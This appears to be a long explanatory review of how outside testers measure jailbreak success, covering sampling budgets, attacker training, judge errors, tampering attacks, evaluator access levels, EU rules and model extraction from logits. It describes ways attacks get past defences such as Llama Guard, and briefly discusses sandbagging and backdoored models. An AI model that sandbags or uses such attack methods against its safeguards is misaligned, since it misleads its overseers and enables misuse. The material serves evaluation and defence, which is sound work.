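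Repeated sampling can also make one attack look better than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG, the gradient-based attack. The study allowed its own method 392 answers per request but allowed GCG only one. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, repeated sampling alone would produce at least one success in 392 answers for 98% of requests.

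Chouldechova and colleagues then sent another study's harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B, sampling 50 answers to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the other study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. A tester who reports the best of many attempts should also report what the plain request achieves with the same number of attempts.

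### Training the attacker during the attack

Hu and colleagues' method, Red-TTT (short for test-time training), updates the attacker's weights during the attack. The attacker is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that the tester can run and train privately. For each forbidden behaviour, the attacker writes a group of prompts, the target answers them, and the software scores the answers. One training step makes the better prompts more likely, and the updated attacker writes the next group. The training changes only a small set of added weights, which the tester resets before the next behaviour.

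A score of success or failure would be of little use here, because if every prompt in a group fails, the attacker has nothing to learn from. Red-TTT therefore gives partial credit. The score $r_i$ of prompt $i$ combines a classifier's confidence that the answer fulfils the forbidden behaviour, a rating of how specific and convincing the answer is, and a small bonus for engaging with the request at all. The rating counts for less if the prompt has drifted away from the original goal. The training step then weights each prompt by

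$$A_i = \frac{e^{s r_i}}{\sum_j e^{s r_j}} - \frac{1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts in the step, including a few of the best from earlier rounds, and $s$ sets how strongly the step favours the top scores. A positive $A_i$ makes a prompt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

For example, suppose three prompts score 0, 2 and 3, and $s$ is 1. The weights are about −0.30, −0.07 and +0.37, so training reinforces only the best prompt. A standard method, which compares each score with the average of 1.67, would reinforce the second prompt too. Red-TTT concentrates on the best prompt because a jailbreak needs only one success, and a higher average doesn't help if every prompt fails. It also raises $s$ each round, so training starts broad and becomes more selective.

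The test used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful behaviours, with 120 attacker prompts per behaviour. The control was the same attacker with the same 120 prompts but no further training. Hu and colleagues ran both from three starting points: a plain attacker, one that followed a published rewriting procedure, and one already trained to write jailbreaks. Averaged over all targets and starting points, the success rate was 55.9% for the control and 72.4% with further training. The table gives the average for each target.

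| Target | One attempt | PAIR | TAP | Repeated sampling | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3% | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

PAIR and TAP did far worse than repeated sampling, although they had the same budget and used the target's answers. An attacker this small may be poor at learning from a long record in its prompt, and a stronger one might reverse this ranking. On Llama-3-8B, the plain attacker, without training, needed about 17 times as many samples to match Red-TTT, but Hu and colleagues don't claim that this figure applies to other targets.

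Red-TTT also succeeded on between 23% and 69% of the behaviours on which the control had failed. Some of these successes are luck, because a second run of plain sampling would also succeed on a few behaviours the first run missed. The gain also depends on the settings. For the plain attacker on Llama-3-8B, the success rate was 66% with Red-TTT and 49% with no training. Replacing Red-TTT's weighting formula with the standard one lowered its rate to 50%, and several other single changes had about the same effect. A tester who chooses the settings badly may learn no more than from plain sampling.

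### Choosing from a library of attacks

A tester can also start from attacks that others have published. There are now far too many to try on every request, so the order matters. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studied this choice with a fixed library of 30 attacks and a budget of five attempts per request, stopping at the first success. It compared four ways of ordering the library:

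- by each attack's past success rate, measured on a separate set of 50 requests;
- by a ranking from GPT-4o, which saw the past rates, the request, and descriptions of the attacks and the target;
- by Thompson sampling, a standard statistical method that starts from the past rates and updates them with results from the current test;
- by GPT-4o's ranking, adjusted for results from the current test.

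Thompson sampling keeps a Beta distribution over each attack's possible success rate on this target. In the study, the past success rate counted for as much as five earlier trials. An attack with a past rate of 80% starts with an expected rate of 0.71, and one with a past rate of 40% starts at 0.43. If the first then fails on three requests and the second succeeds on three, their expected rates become 0.50 and 0.60. Before each request, the method draws one random value from each attack's distribution and tries the attacks from highest value to lowest. The value drawn for an attack with little evidence is sometimes high, so such attacks still get tried.

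On undefended models, the order made little difference by the fifth attempt. The success rate within five attempts was 99% for all four methods on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 87% to 90% on Gemma-4-26B, and 77% to 80% on GPT-5.2. The study then tested GPT-5.2 with three published defences, one at a time. Backtranslation tries to reconstruct the intent behind a prompt, SmoothLLM checks whether the answers stay consistent when the prompt changes slightly, and Llama Guard is a classifier that detects harmful content. The table shows success within five attempts.

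| Defence around GPT-5.2 | Past rates | GPT-4o's ranking | Thompson sampling | GPT-4o's ranking with current results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| Backtranslation | 62.0% | 67.0% | 62.2% | 67.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 51.0% | 54.0% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| Llama Guard | 19.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 34.6% |

The last row is the most important for a tester. With the same model, defence, attacks and budget, the measured success rate was 19% or 34.6% depending on the order of the attacks. Llama Guard had made the attacks' past success rates misleading. The attack with the best record fell out of the top ten, and the seventh-ranked attack became the most effective. A tester who relied on those past rates would have overestimated the system's robustness.

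The past rates were valuable on the undefended model, though. The order based on them succeeded on 77% of requests to GPT-5.2, compared with only 19% for a random order. Thompson sampling reached 64% without past rates, because it learned during the test. GPT-4o's rankings took about 12,000 tokens per request (some 90% of them cached), more than most of the attacks used, but the ranking runs on the tester's side and doesn't use up queries to the target.

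Neither study shows how easily an outsider could jailbreak a leading system today. The strongest targets were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI has since released several newer models, including its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The defences were research tools, not the combined monitors and account bans that a company uses to protect its own product. Five or 120 attempts may also be too many or too few, depending on how quickly the owner bans an account. The comparisons seem more likely to carry over than the rates, though a new safeguard can change the rankings on any model.

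### When the judge is wrong

All these rates count answers that a judge marked as successes. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three small open-weight models with three judges. The first and simplest judge looked for refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model that scored how specific and convincing an answer was. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data and translates the answer back. Its success rate was 96.0% by the first judge, 62.7% by the second and 2.7% by the third, so it ranked first among the eight attacks by two judges and last by the other. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers chosen for scoring merely translated the request, without refusing or helping.

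Suppose that a test produces 1,000 answers, of which 20 are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers, which is 18. It also misflags 3% of the 980 harmless ones, which is about 29. The tester reports about 47 successes, more than twice the true number, and most of them are false. The general formula, which Chouldechova and colleagues give in different notation, is

$$\text{reported rate} = t\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

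where $p$ is the true rate of harmful answers, $t$ is the share of them that the judge catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless answers that it misflags. If half the answers had been harmful, 97% of this judge's flags would have been correct. In the example only 38% are. A judge that performs well on a balanced validation set can therefore do badly on a well-defended model, where real successes are rare.

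A tester who knows $t$ and $f$ can work backwards to the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{t - f}$$

In the example, this gives (0.047 − 0.03) / 0.87, or about 2%, which is the true rate. But the result is sensitive to $f$. If the judge misflags 4% and the tester still assumes 3%, the corrected rate is about 3.1%, more than 50% above the true rate. The error rates also vary with the target and the attack, so a tester can't measure them once and reuse them everywhere. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each system, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

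More attempts make false alarms more likely. If an attack counts as successful when any of its answers gets flagged, the judge has a new chance to be wrong with every attempt. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which misflags 1% of harmless answers would credit an attack with success on 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts, even if every answer was harmless. At 3% and 100 attempts, the figure would be 95%. (This assumes independent errors, and a judge often repeats the same one.)

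*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how large these errors are in practice by comparing four published judges with human labels on 6,642 answers, which four open-weight models gave under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The human labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result is therefore weak evidence of a judge's accuracy on all answers, but it does apply to the flagged answers, which make up a success rate. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, although the percentages printed beside these counts are swapped.

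One of those four judges, the HarmBench classifier, supplies part of the reward in Red-TTT and also helps decide its final score. Training against a judge can produce prompts whose answers fool the judge without being harmful. Hu and colleagues recognised the problem and rescored the plain attacker's answers with a separate Gemini model under two other rubrics. Red-TTT still scored higher than repeated sampling, which supports the ranking, but the exact rates remain less certain.

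Better instructions can improve a judge considerably. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) used a panel of three models from different companies and counted a success when at least two agreed. The panel was checked against 1,100 human-labelled answers. With a widely used rubric, it caught 90.6% of the harmful answers on average, but only 66.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful, because it tended to flag any answer that engaged with the topic. With a new rubric, based on whether the answer would help someone do harm, 91.3% of the flagged answers were harmful, though the panel caught slightly fewer of the harmful answers (86.0%). When there are only a few reported successes, people can read the flagged answers themselves.

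### What a clean result is worth

If a tester makes hundreds of attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero, but the tester can put an upper bound on it. If each attempt had a chance $p$ of success, the probability of 300 independent failures would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This is 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, this upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. A 1% chance per attempt is still enough for a persistent attacker. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success, which a small query budget may not allow.

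What the result shows also depends on how the tester spread the 300 attempts across requests. Single attempts at 300 different requests could all fail even if the model always complies with one request in a hundred, while 300 attempts at one request tell the tester little about any other. In both cases, the bound holds only if the judge would have noticed a success and, as with classifiers, only for attempts of the same kind.

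A fixed test sends the same list of prompts to every model. It is easy to run and repeat, and it shows whether a known weakness has returned after an update. But the owner can train the model or tune a filter until the listed prompts fail, and a slightly different prompt may still work. In an adaptive test, the tester finds out what stopped an attempt, changes the attack to get around it and tries again, as UK AISI did when OpenAI let it work on one safeguard layer at a time. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attackers routinely defeat defences that had looked almost perfect in fixed tests.

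Automated attacks differ in how much they can adapt. PAIR and TAP change the prompt, and Red-TTT changes the attacker's weights. Gautam and colleagues let an AI coding agent rewrite the whole attack program after each round of results. Against GPT-4.1, an agent that could adjust only numerical settings averaged 46% success in the later rounds, one that could also add new prompt templates averaged 64%, and one that could change any part of the program averaged 79%. Developing two sets of prompts this way, one of them against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, cost \$116 and took about 15 hours, so a small outside team could do it. However, Nasr and colleagues still consider people the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defence.

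### The conditions behind a success rate

The ranking of two attacks can reverse when the query budget changes. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that uses one fixed template with an attack that rewrites the request over several rounds, both on Vicuna-7B. The template scored 32% with one answer per goal, and the rewriting attack scored 64% with up to 25. When each was allowed up to five answers, the template scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The second comparison also gave the rewriting attack one starting point instead of five, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The budget should include the number of separate searches and the stopping rule, as well as the number of answers.

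The result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Companies update and withdraw models without notice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only open-weight models partly for this reason, and partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions. Results also depend on sampling settings. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a moderate rise in temperature barely changed the average success rate for single answers, but gave more requests a small chance of success, which raised the best-of-49 rate.

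The safeguard configuration can matter as much as the model. When attacks were tried in order of past success, the success rate within five attempts was 77% against GPT-5.2 alone and 19% against GPT-5.2 behind Llama Guard. If a tester attacks a model with its filters off and the owner quotes the result for the finished product, the figure describes a different system from the one being sold. The owner can prevent this confusion without revealing how the safeguards work by giving each combination of model, filters and settings an identifier and keeping that combination unchanged during the test. Readers can then tell whether two results refer to the same system.

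## What does access beyond prompts and answers add to a test?

If a model never gives a forbidden answer during a test, it may be unable to give one, or it may be able to but refuse. A filter may also have blocked the prompts, or the tester may have written poor ones. These cases call for different responses from the owner, but they can look identical to someone who sees only the answers. The extra signals and controls that an owner can turn on are useful mainly because they help distinguish these cases.

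### Reasoning traces, helpful-only models and filter switches

Many language models now write out a chain of thought before they answer, and their owners often hide the raw version from users. The raw trace can help testers distinguish ignorance from deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model gives a wrong answer to a question about making a toxin, the trace may show that it didn't know the answer, or that it worked out the right one and then wrote something else. A test that misses sandbagging underestimates the model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues add that traces can reveal dangerous patterns of reasoning. A harmless-looking trace proves less because, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

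A helpful-only model reveals abilities that refusals hide. If the public version refuses 95 of 100 dangerous questions, the tester has measured its knowledge on only five. The helpful-only version answers nearly all of them, which gives an estimate of what a future jailbreak could expose. The estimate may be off because the two versions were trained differently and may differ in more than their willingness to answer.

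Testers who can turn off a system's safety classifiers can find weaknesses in the model that the classifiers hide. Suppose a classifier lets through 5% of attacks, and the model complies with 10% of attacks when the classifier is off. If the two failures are independent, about 0.5% of attacks get past both. If the prompts that fool the classifier also tend to fool the model, up to 5% could. A tester who can only attack the whole system sees the combined rate, and can't tell that the model would comply with one attack in ten if someone found a way around the classifier. Testers should therefore attack each layer alone and then the complete system.

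### Log-probabilities and rare answers

Rare failures are unlikely to appear in a sample of ordinary size. Suppose a model gives a particular forbidden answer with probability 1 in 10,000. A tester needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (3 × 10,000, by the same arithmetic as for a run of failed attempts). With 1,000 samples, the tester would miss it about nine times in ten.

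With log-probabilities, the tester can write the answer down and have the model score it. The software feeds in the prompt followed by the answer and reads off, at each position, the probability that the model gives to the answer's next token. The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum:

$$\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

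For example, an answer of four tokens might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −3.91, −2.30 and −2.30, which add up to −9.21, the logarithm of 1 in 10,000. Calculating the probability this way takes one query instead of 30,000. It also shows that the second token lowers the probability most. If an attacker can get the model past the first two tokens, for instance by supplying them, the chance of the rest is 1 in 100.

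The method gives the probability of one exact wording, but a model can express the same dangerous content in many ways, so the total probability of that content is higher than the score for any single answer. The interface must also score tokens that the tester supplies, because one that returns only the few most likely tokens may leave out a token the tester needs. If the model reasons before answering, the answer's probability depends on the reasoning, so the tester has to sample many reasoning traces and average over them.

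Log-probabilities also make ordinary measurements more precise. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. If the tester samples one answer per question, chance alone will typically move the score about five percentage points up or down. Reading the probability of each correct option removes that error. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an owner who can't offer much time could partly make up for it by sharing log-probabilities, since the tester would need fewer samples. However, log-probabilities can also reveal details of the model's architecture.

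### Activations, fine-tuning and gradients

Activations, the values computed inside the network, can reveal information in the model that rarely appears in its answers. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. Using only prompts, a tester can tell the model that the user is conservative in some conversations and liberal in others, then compare the answers. Matching answers show only that the model didn't pander on those questions. A tester who can see the activations can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the user's politics from them. If no probe can do so, the model probably hasn't kept the information, which is better evidence that it won't pander on other questions either.

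A successful probe is hard to interpret, because it can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a method that addresses this, called concept erasure, in which the tester removes a concept from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

A tester who can alter a model's activations can run a latent-space attack, which adds numbers to the activations partway through the network to put it directly into a state in which it complies. An ordinary jailbreak has to find words that produce such a state. A latent-space attack can therefore expose a failure whose trigger the tester would never have guessed, but it may also produce states that no text could cause.

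Fine-tuning exposes abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. The tester trains the model on a small number of examples and checks whether the missing behaviour returns. The ability was probably already there if the behaviour returns after very little training, but if it takes a lot of training, the tester may have taught the model something new.

Gradients help the tester find inputs that nobody would think of trying. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, far too many to search blindly. For images, one backward pass through the network gives the gradient that a score-based attack needs thousands of queries to estimate. For text, where tokens can't change by small amounts, attacks such as GCG use the gradient to list promising replacements, then run the model to see which work. The resulting strings often look like nonsense,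 and Casper and colleagues argue that a person or a black-box search would be very unlikely to find them. According to Tlaie and Farrell, gradients can also help detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when a certain phrase appears.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues combine these points into a general argument. Queries that find no failure can't prove that none exists, so black-box testers must guess which inputs matter, and their results depend on those guesses. When testers do find a failure, they can't trace it to a component of the model, so the usual remedy is to train the model on the bad example and hope that the correction generalises.

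Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access makes attacks stronger and more efficient, and lets testers study the model's internal workings, which can provide evidence that a failure is absent. They hold that this is true even of a model that the public will only ever use as a black box. They also want testers to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. They conclude that every audit should state what access the auditors had, and that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access.

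The first premise applies to white-box attacks too, since a failed search with gradients doesn't prove that a model is safe. Proving that would require a thorough understanding of the network, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to achieve this for large models. They also concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that people write some of the best ones. The recommendation to disclose access still holds. But whether testers learn much more about a language model from deeper access is an empirical question, and their paper could only partly answer it because it reviewed earlier work.

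### What tampering attacks predict

Che, Casper and colleagues ran a direct comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to forget biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions from each of eight "unlearning" methods and added one published model, for a total of 65. They measured what the models still knew with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

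Each model underwent 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt. Two used gradients to choose tokens, one used token probabilities, one used a language model as the attacker, and one added a hand-written introduction claiming that experts had checked the answers. The other six attacks tampered with the model itself. Two altered its activations, one deleted the least important 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, either on harmless encyclopedia text or on biology papers.

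The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the best version from each of several methods. The last column is a score for general conversation, which shows whether unlearning damaged the model.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
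| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge almost completely, but tampering with the model brought nearly all of it back. Only the TAR model resisted tampering, and it could barely hold a conversation. Two of the prompt attacks used gradients, so white-box access alone doesn't explain the difference. Changing the model recovered knowledge that a better search for prompts did not, although each prompt attack had the difficult task of finding one addition that worked for every question.

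Fine-tuning might have taught the models the answers, but one result makes this unlikely. A single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. So little harmless text could hardly have taught the hazardous material, which must still have been in the weights. (Che and colleagues describe all their fine-tuning attacks as taking at most 16 steps, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50. The single-step result doesn't depend on this.)

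For a tester concerned with future jailbreaks, it matters more whether tampering predicts the success of prompt attacks. Che and colleagues ran two biology fine-tuning attacks, one that changed all the weights and one that changed only a small added set. The better of the two did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. They then tried a private attack from UK AISI that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

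Fine-tuning is less useful for predicting the success of prompt attacks. For representation rerouting, fine-tuning reached 66%, while the best prompt reached 28%. Milder tampering, such as altering activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, correlated more closely with prompt attack success. The correlations were weaker for UK AISI's attack, and only those for weight deletion and harmless fine-tuning were still clear.

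The results of prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, at between 0.78 and 0.97. Tampering attacks correlated less with them and with each other, so they seem to provide different information. Che and colleagues tested this by predicting the worst prompt attack on each model from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. The variance explained rose from about 59% to 69%, a useful but modest gain.

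The predictions did not carry over well to a different task. Tampering results on WMDP-Bio were only weakly related to the models' performance on UK AISI's own biology test. A second experiment tested nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but tampering did not clearly correlate with most prompt attacks, possibly because nine models are too few to show a correlation. Tampering did correlate well with a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation.

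The results support the claim that testing with prompts alone can badly underestimate the knowledge in a model more strongly than the claim that tampering reveals future jailbreaks. Casper is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent test of his argument. Every model tested was a variant of one small Llama model, and nobody has shown that the figures hold for the largest models. *TamperBench* (2026) may make wider comparisons easier because it combines many tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit. It measures general ability alongside harmfulness, so that a model broken by tampering isn't mistaken for a safe one.

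### Testing a product and bounding what a model can do

An owner could reply that a black-box test is the realistic one, because most outside attackers can only send prompts and read answers. On this view, deeper access produces false alarms, since a failure that appears only when someone changes the model's activations doesn't threaten the product if the public can't change them.

The reply is right about tests of whether a product will resist its users. The tester should attack the product as sold, with filters and account bans on and a realistic budget. Representation rerouting does well in such a test. The best prompt attack raised the model's score by two points, and a report that gave only the 66% from tampering would misrepresent the risk from ordinary users.

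Owners also use test results to decide how much depends on their safeguards. If even a fine-tuned, helpful-only version of the model can't help someone build a weapon, a jailbreak matters much less. If it can, preventing that misuse depends on refusals, filters and the security of the weights. A test of the product with its safeguards on can't distinguish these cases, because a good result may come from a weak model or a strong safeguard.

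Attackers can sometimes do more than send prompts, too. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as ten training examples jailbroke GPT-3.5. Thieves may steal the weights, or the owner may later publish them. In those cases the fine-tuning result represents a realistic attack.

The two tests therefore need different access, and testers should state which one they ran. For a product test, the tester mostly needs the finished system and enough queries, although being able to turn off each safeguard separately makes the work faster. To estimate the most a model can do, the tester needs at least a helpful-only version and preferably fine-tuning access. Activations and gradients are most useful when the tester suspects sandbagging or a backdoor, since more prompts may never reveal either.

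### AL1, AL2 and AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three levels, so companies and evaluators can describe an arrangement briefly. The table leaves out some smaller items.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals and controls | Prompts and answers, raw reasoning, helpful-only versions, versions saved during training, filter switches | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over sampling, filter responses | All activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards the tester's own objective, direct access to the filters |
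| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, design and performance of the safeguards, statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used when the model runs | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

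They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for releases with significantly greater abilities. AL3 might suit a model whose abilities have jumped, when the decision to release it depends on the test. They consider AL2 clearly within reach for leading companies today. As of January 2026, they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. (The embedded assessments of 2026 came later.)

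Information has its own scale because it helps testers answer different questions from those they can answer with model access. It covers training data, the set-up of the deployed system, internal tests and safeguards. For each of these, an owner can disclose a little, a substantial amount or nearly everything. For example, an owner could confirm only that an outside finding doesn't contradict its internal results, as OpenAI once did for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The owner could also describe its methods or hand over the full transcripts. With transcripts, the tester can check whether the model failed an internal test because it lacked the ability or because the test was poor.

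Time limits what a tester can do with other kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say that in one to three weeks, a team can often find only obvious weaknesses with existing tools, and usually can't design new tests, build software around the model or repeat failed runs. More documents help little if the team has no time to read them, and deeper model access usually takes more time to use. But during a long test, the owner may keep changing the model, so the version tested may differ from the one released.

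The levels can hide important differences. AL1 is supposed to come with minimal information, but it includes the design and performance of the safety filters, which Charnock and colleagues elsewhere classify as substantial disclosure. They also let a company choose separate levels for access, information and time. A report should therefore list the signals as well as the level, because readers may not know from "AL2" alone whether the testers could fine-tune the model.

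### What the EU Code asks for

The three levels are also an attempt to interpret European rules. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Companies that sign it must test a model themselves and also have independent outsiders evaluate it. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

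Appendix 3.4 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, requires companies to give evaluation teams "adequate access" to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Teams must also receive relevant information, such as the system prompt and past results, and enough time and computing power. Companies may consider the security risks of deeper access. They may not store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs or outputs without the evaluators' permission, which protects the secrecy of the test questions.

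The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice is the method that companies with such models generally accept as best, and the state of the art goes further. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods.

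This mapping is plausible, but it makes AL1 look more acceptable than it probably is. Under the Code's opening principles, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, for drawing out a model's abilities. Evaluators must also match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. For a model with serious capabilities, these requirements would be hard to meet with an AL1 test, which has no fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that following best practice may not be enough to comply, and that others may read the Code differently.

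The Code gives the 20 business days as an example, although Charnock and colleagues describe them as a requirement. It says a period of at least 20 days is appropriate for "most" risks and methods. The figure doesn't come from common practice, since some evaluators had only a week. A company could argue that a simple, well-established test needs less time, and a team developing a new white-box method could argue for more.

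The wording of the Code varies slightly between copies. In the Commission's July 2025 text, a company that claims a model is as safe as an earlier one must compare their architectures as well as their abilities and safeguards. The Institute's copy omits architecture but specifies that the benchmarks must cover both general abilities and the particular risk. These differences could affect which models need outside evaluators, but not what access those evaluators receive.

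The official interpretation developed in 2026, but mostly on other points. In July, the EU's AI Office told companies that monitoring after release can include analysing how people actually use a model, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). This clarifies Measure 3.5, which Charnock and colleagues rely on to argue that evaluators should get helpful-only versions and reasoning traces before release. Their argument is unaffected, because the clarification is about what companies monitor. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, examines who inside a company should manage risk. The Commission's workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, covers evaluators' qualifications and independence. None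 of these appears to settle when a company must provide log-probabilities, fine-tuning or gradients, so owners and testers still have to negotiate each of them.

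## What can a tester learn about the model from its answers?

The answers a tester collects while looking for failures also reveal information about the model. With enough answers, someone can work out facts the owner meant to hide or build a competing model. Both are forms of model extraction, and an attacker can do either through the same interface everyone else uses.

In parameter recovery, the attacker tries to learn some of the model's weights or a fact about its architecture, such as the size of a layer. In behaviour copying, the attacker trains another model, with its own weights, to give similar answers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviewed more than 100 papers on model stealing and defences against it, and found that most of the attacks train a copy. A copy with high accuracy does the original's job about as well, while one with high fidelity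 gives the same answer as the original on every input, even when the original is wrong.

The attack an owner should worry about depends on what the owner wants to keep secret. To learn the architecture, a tester has to recover parameters from the model, because a copy trained on its answers can have any architecture. A competitor who wants the product's abilities can ignore the weights and train on good answers. A tester can rarely infer the training methods from the answers, but a competitor who trains on the model's written-out reasoning gets some of the benefit of those methods without knowing them. A tester may also expose safeguards, either by recovering the hidden instructions that the owner puts before a conversation or by training a copy of a filter.

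### Recovering a layer from the logits

Earlier attacks recovered whole networks almost exactly, but only small ones built from a simple kind of unit. They measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, which isn't possible when the inputs are tokens, and they can't handle several parts of a modern language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that starts from the output instead and recovers only the last layer.

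Just before this layer, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, called the hidden vector. The length $h$ is the model's width. The last layer is a table of weights $W$, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each hidden number. It turns the hidden vector $g$ into the list of logits $z$:

$$z = W g$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Each list of its logits therefore contains 32,000 numbers, but only 4,096 numbers determine the whole list.

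A model with five tokens and a width of two works the same way. Each logit in the table is the first hidden number times the first weight in its row, plus the second hidden number times the second weight.

| Token | Row of $W$ | Prompt 1, $g = (1, 2)$ | Prompt 2, $g = (3, 1)$ | Prompt 3, $g = (2, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
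| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The tester sees the three lists of logits but not $W$ or the hidden vectors. The third list is the second minus the first, so it adds no new direction. No later prompt will add one either, because any pair of hidden numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The tester will never find more than two independent lists, which shows that the width is two.

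Nobody can spot such relations by eye in thousands of lists, so the tester puts the lists side by side in a table and computes its singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. The number of non-zero singular values is the width. For the three lists above, the values are about 10.7, 5.6 and 0. In practice, rounding errors keep the last values slightly above zero, so the tester looks for where the values drop sharply.

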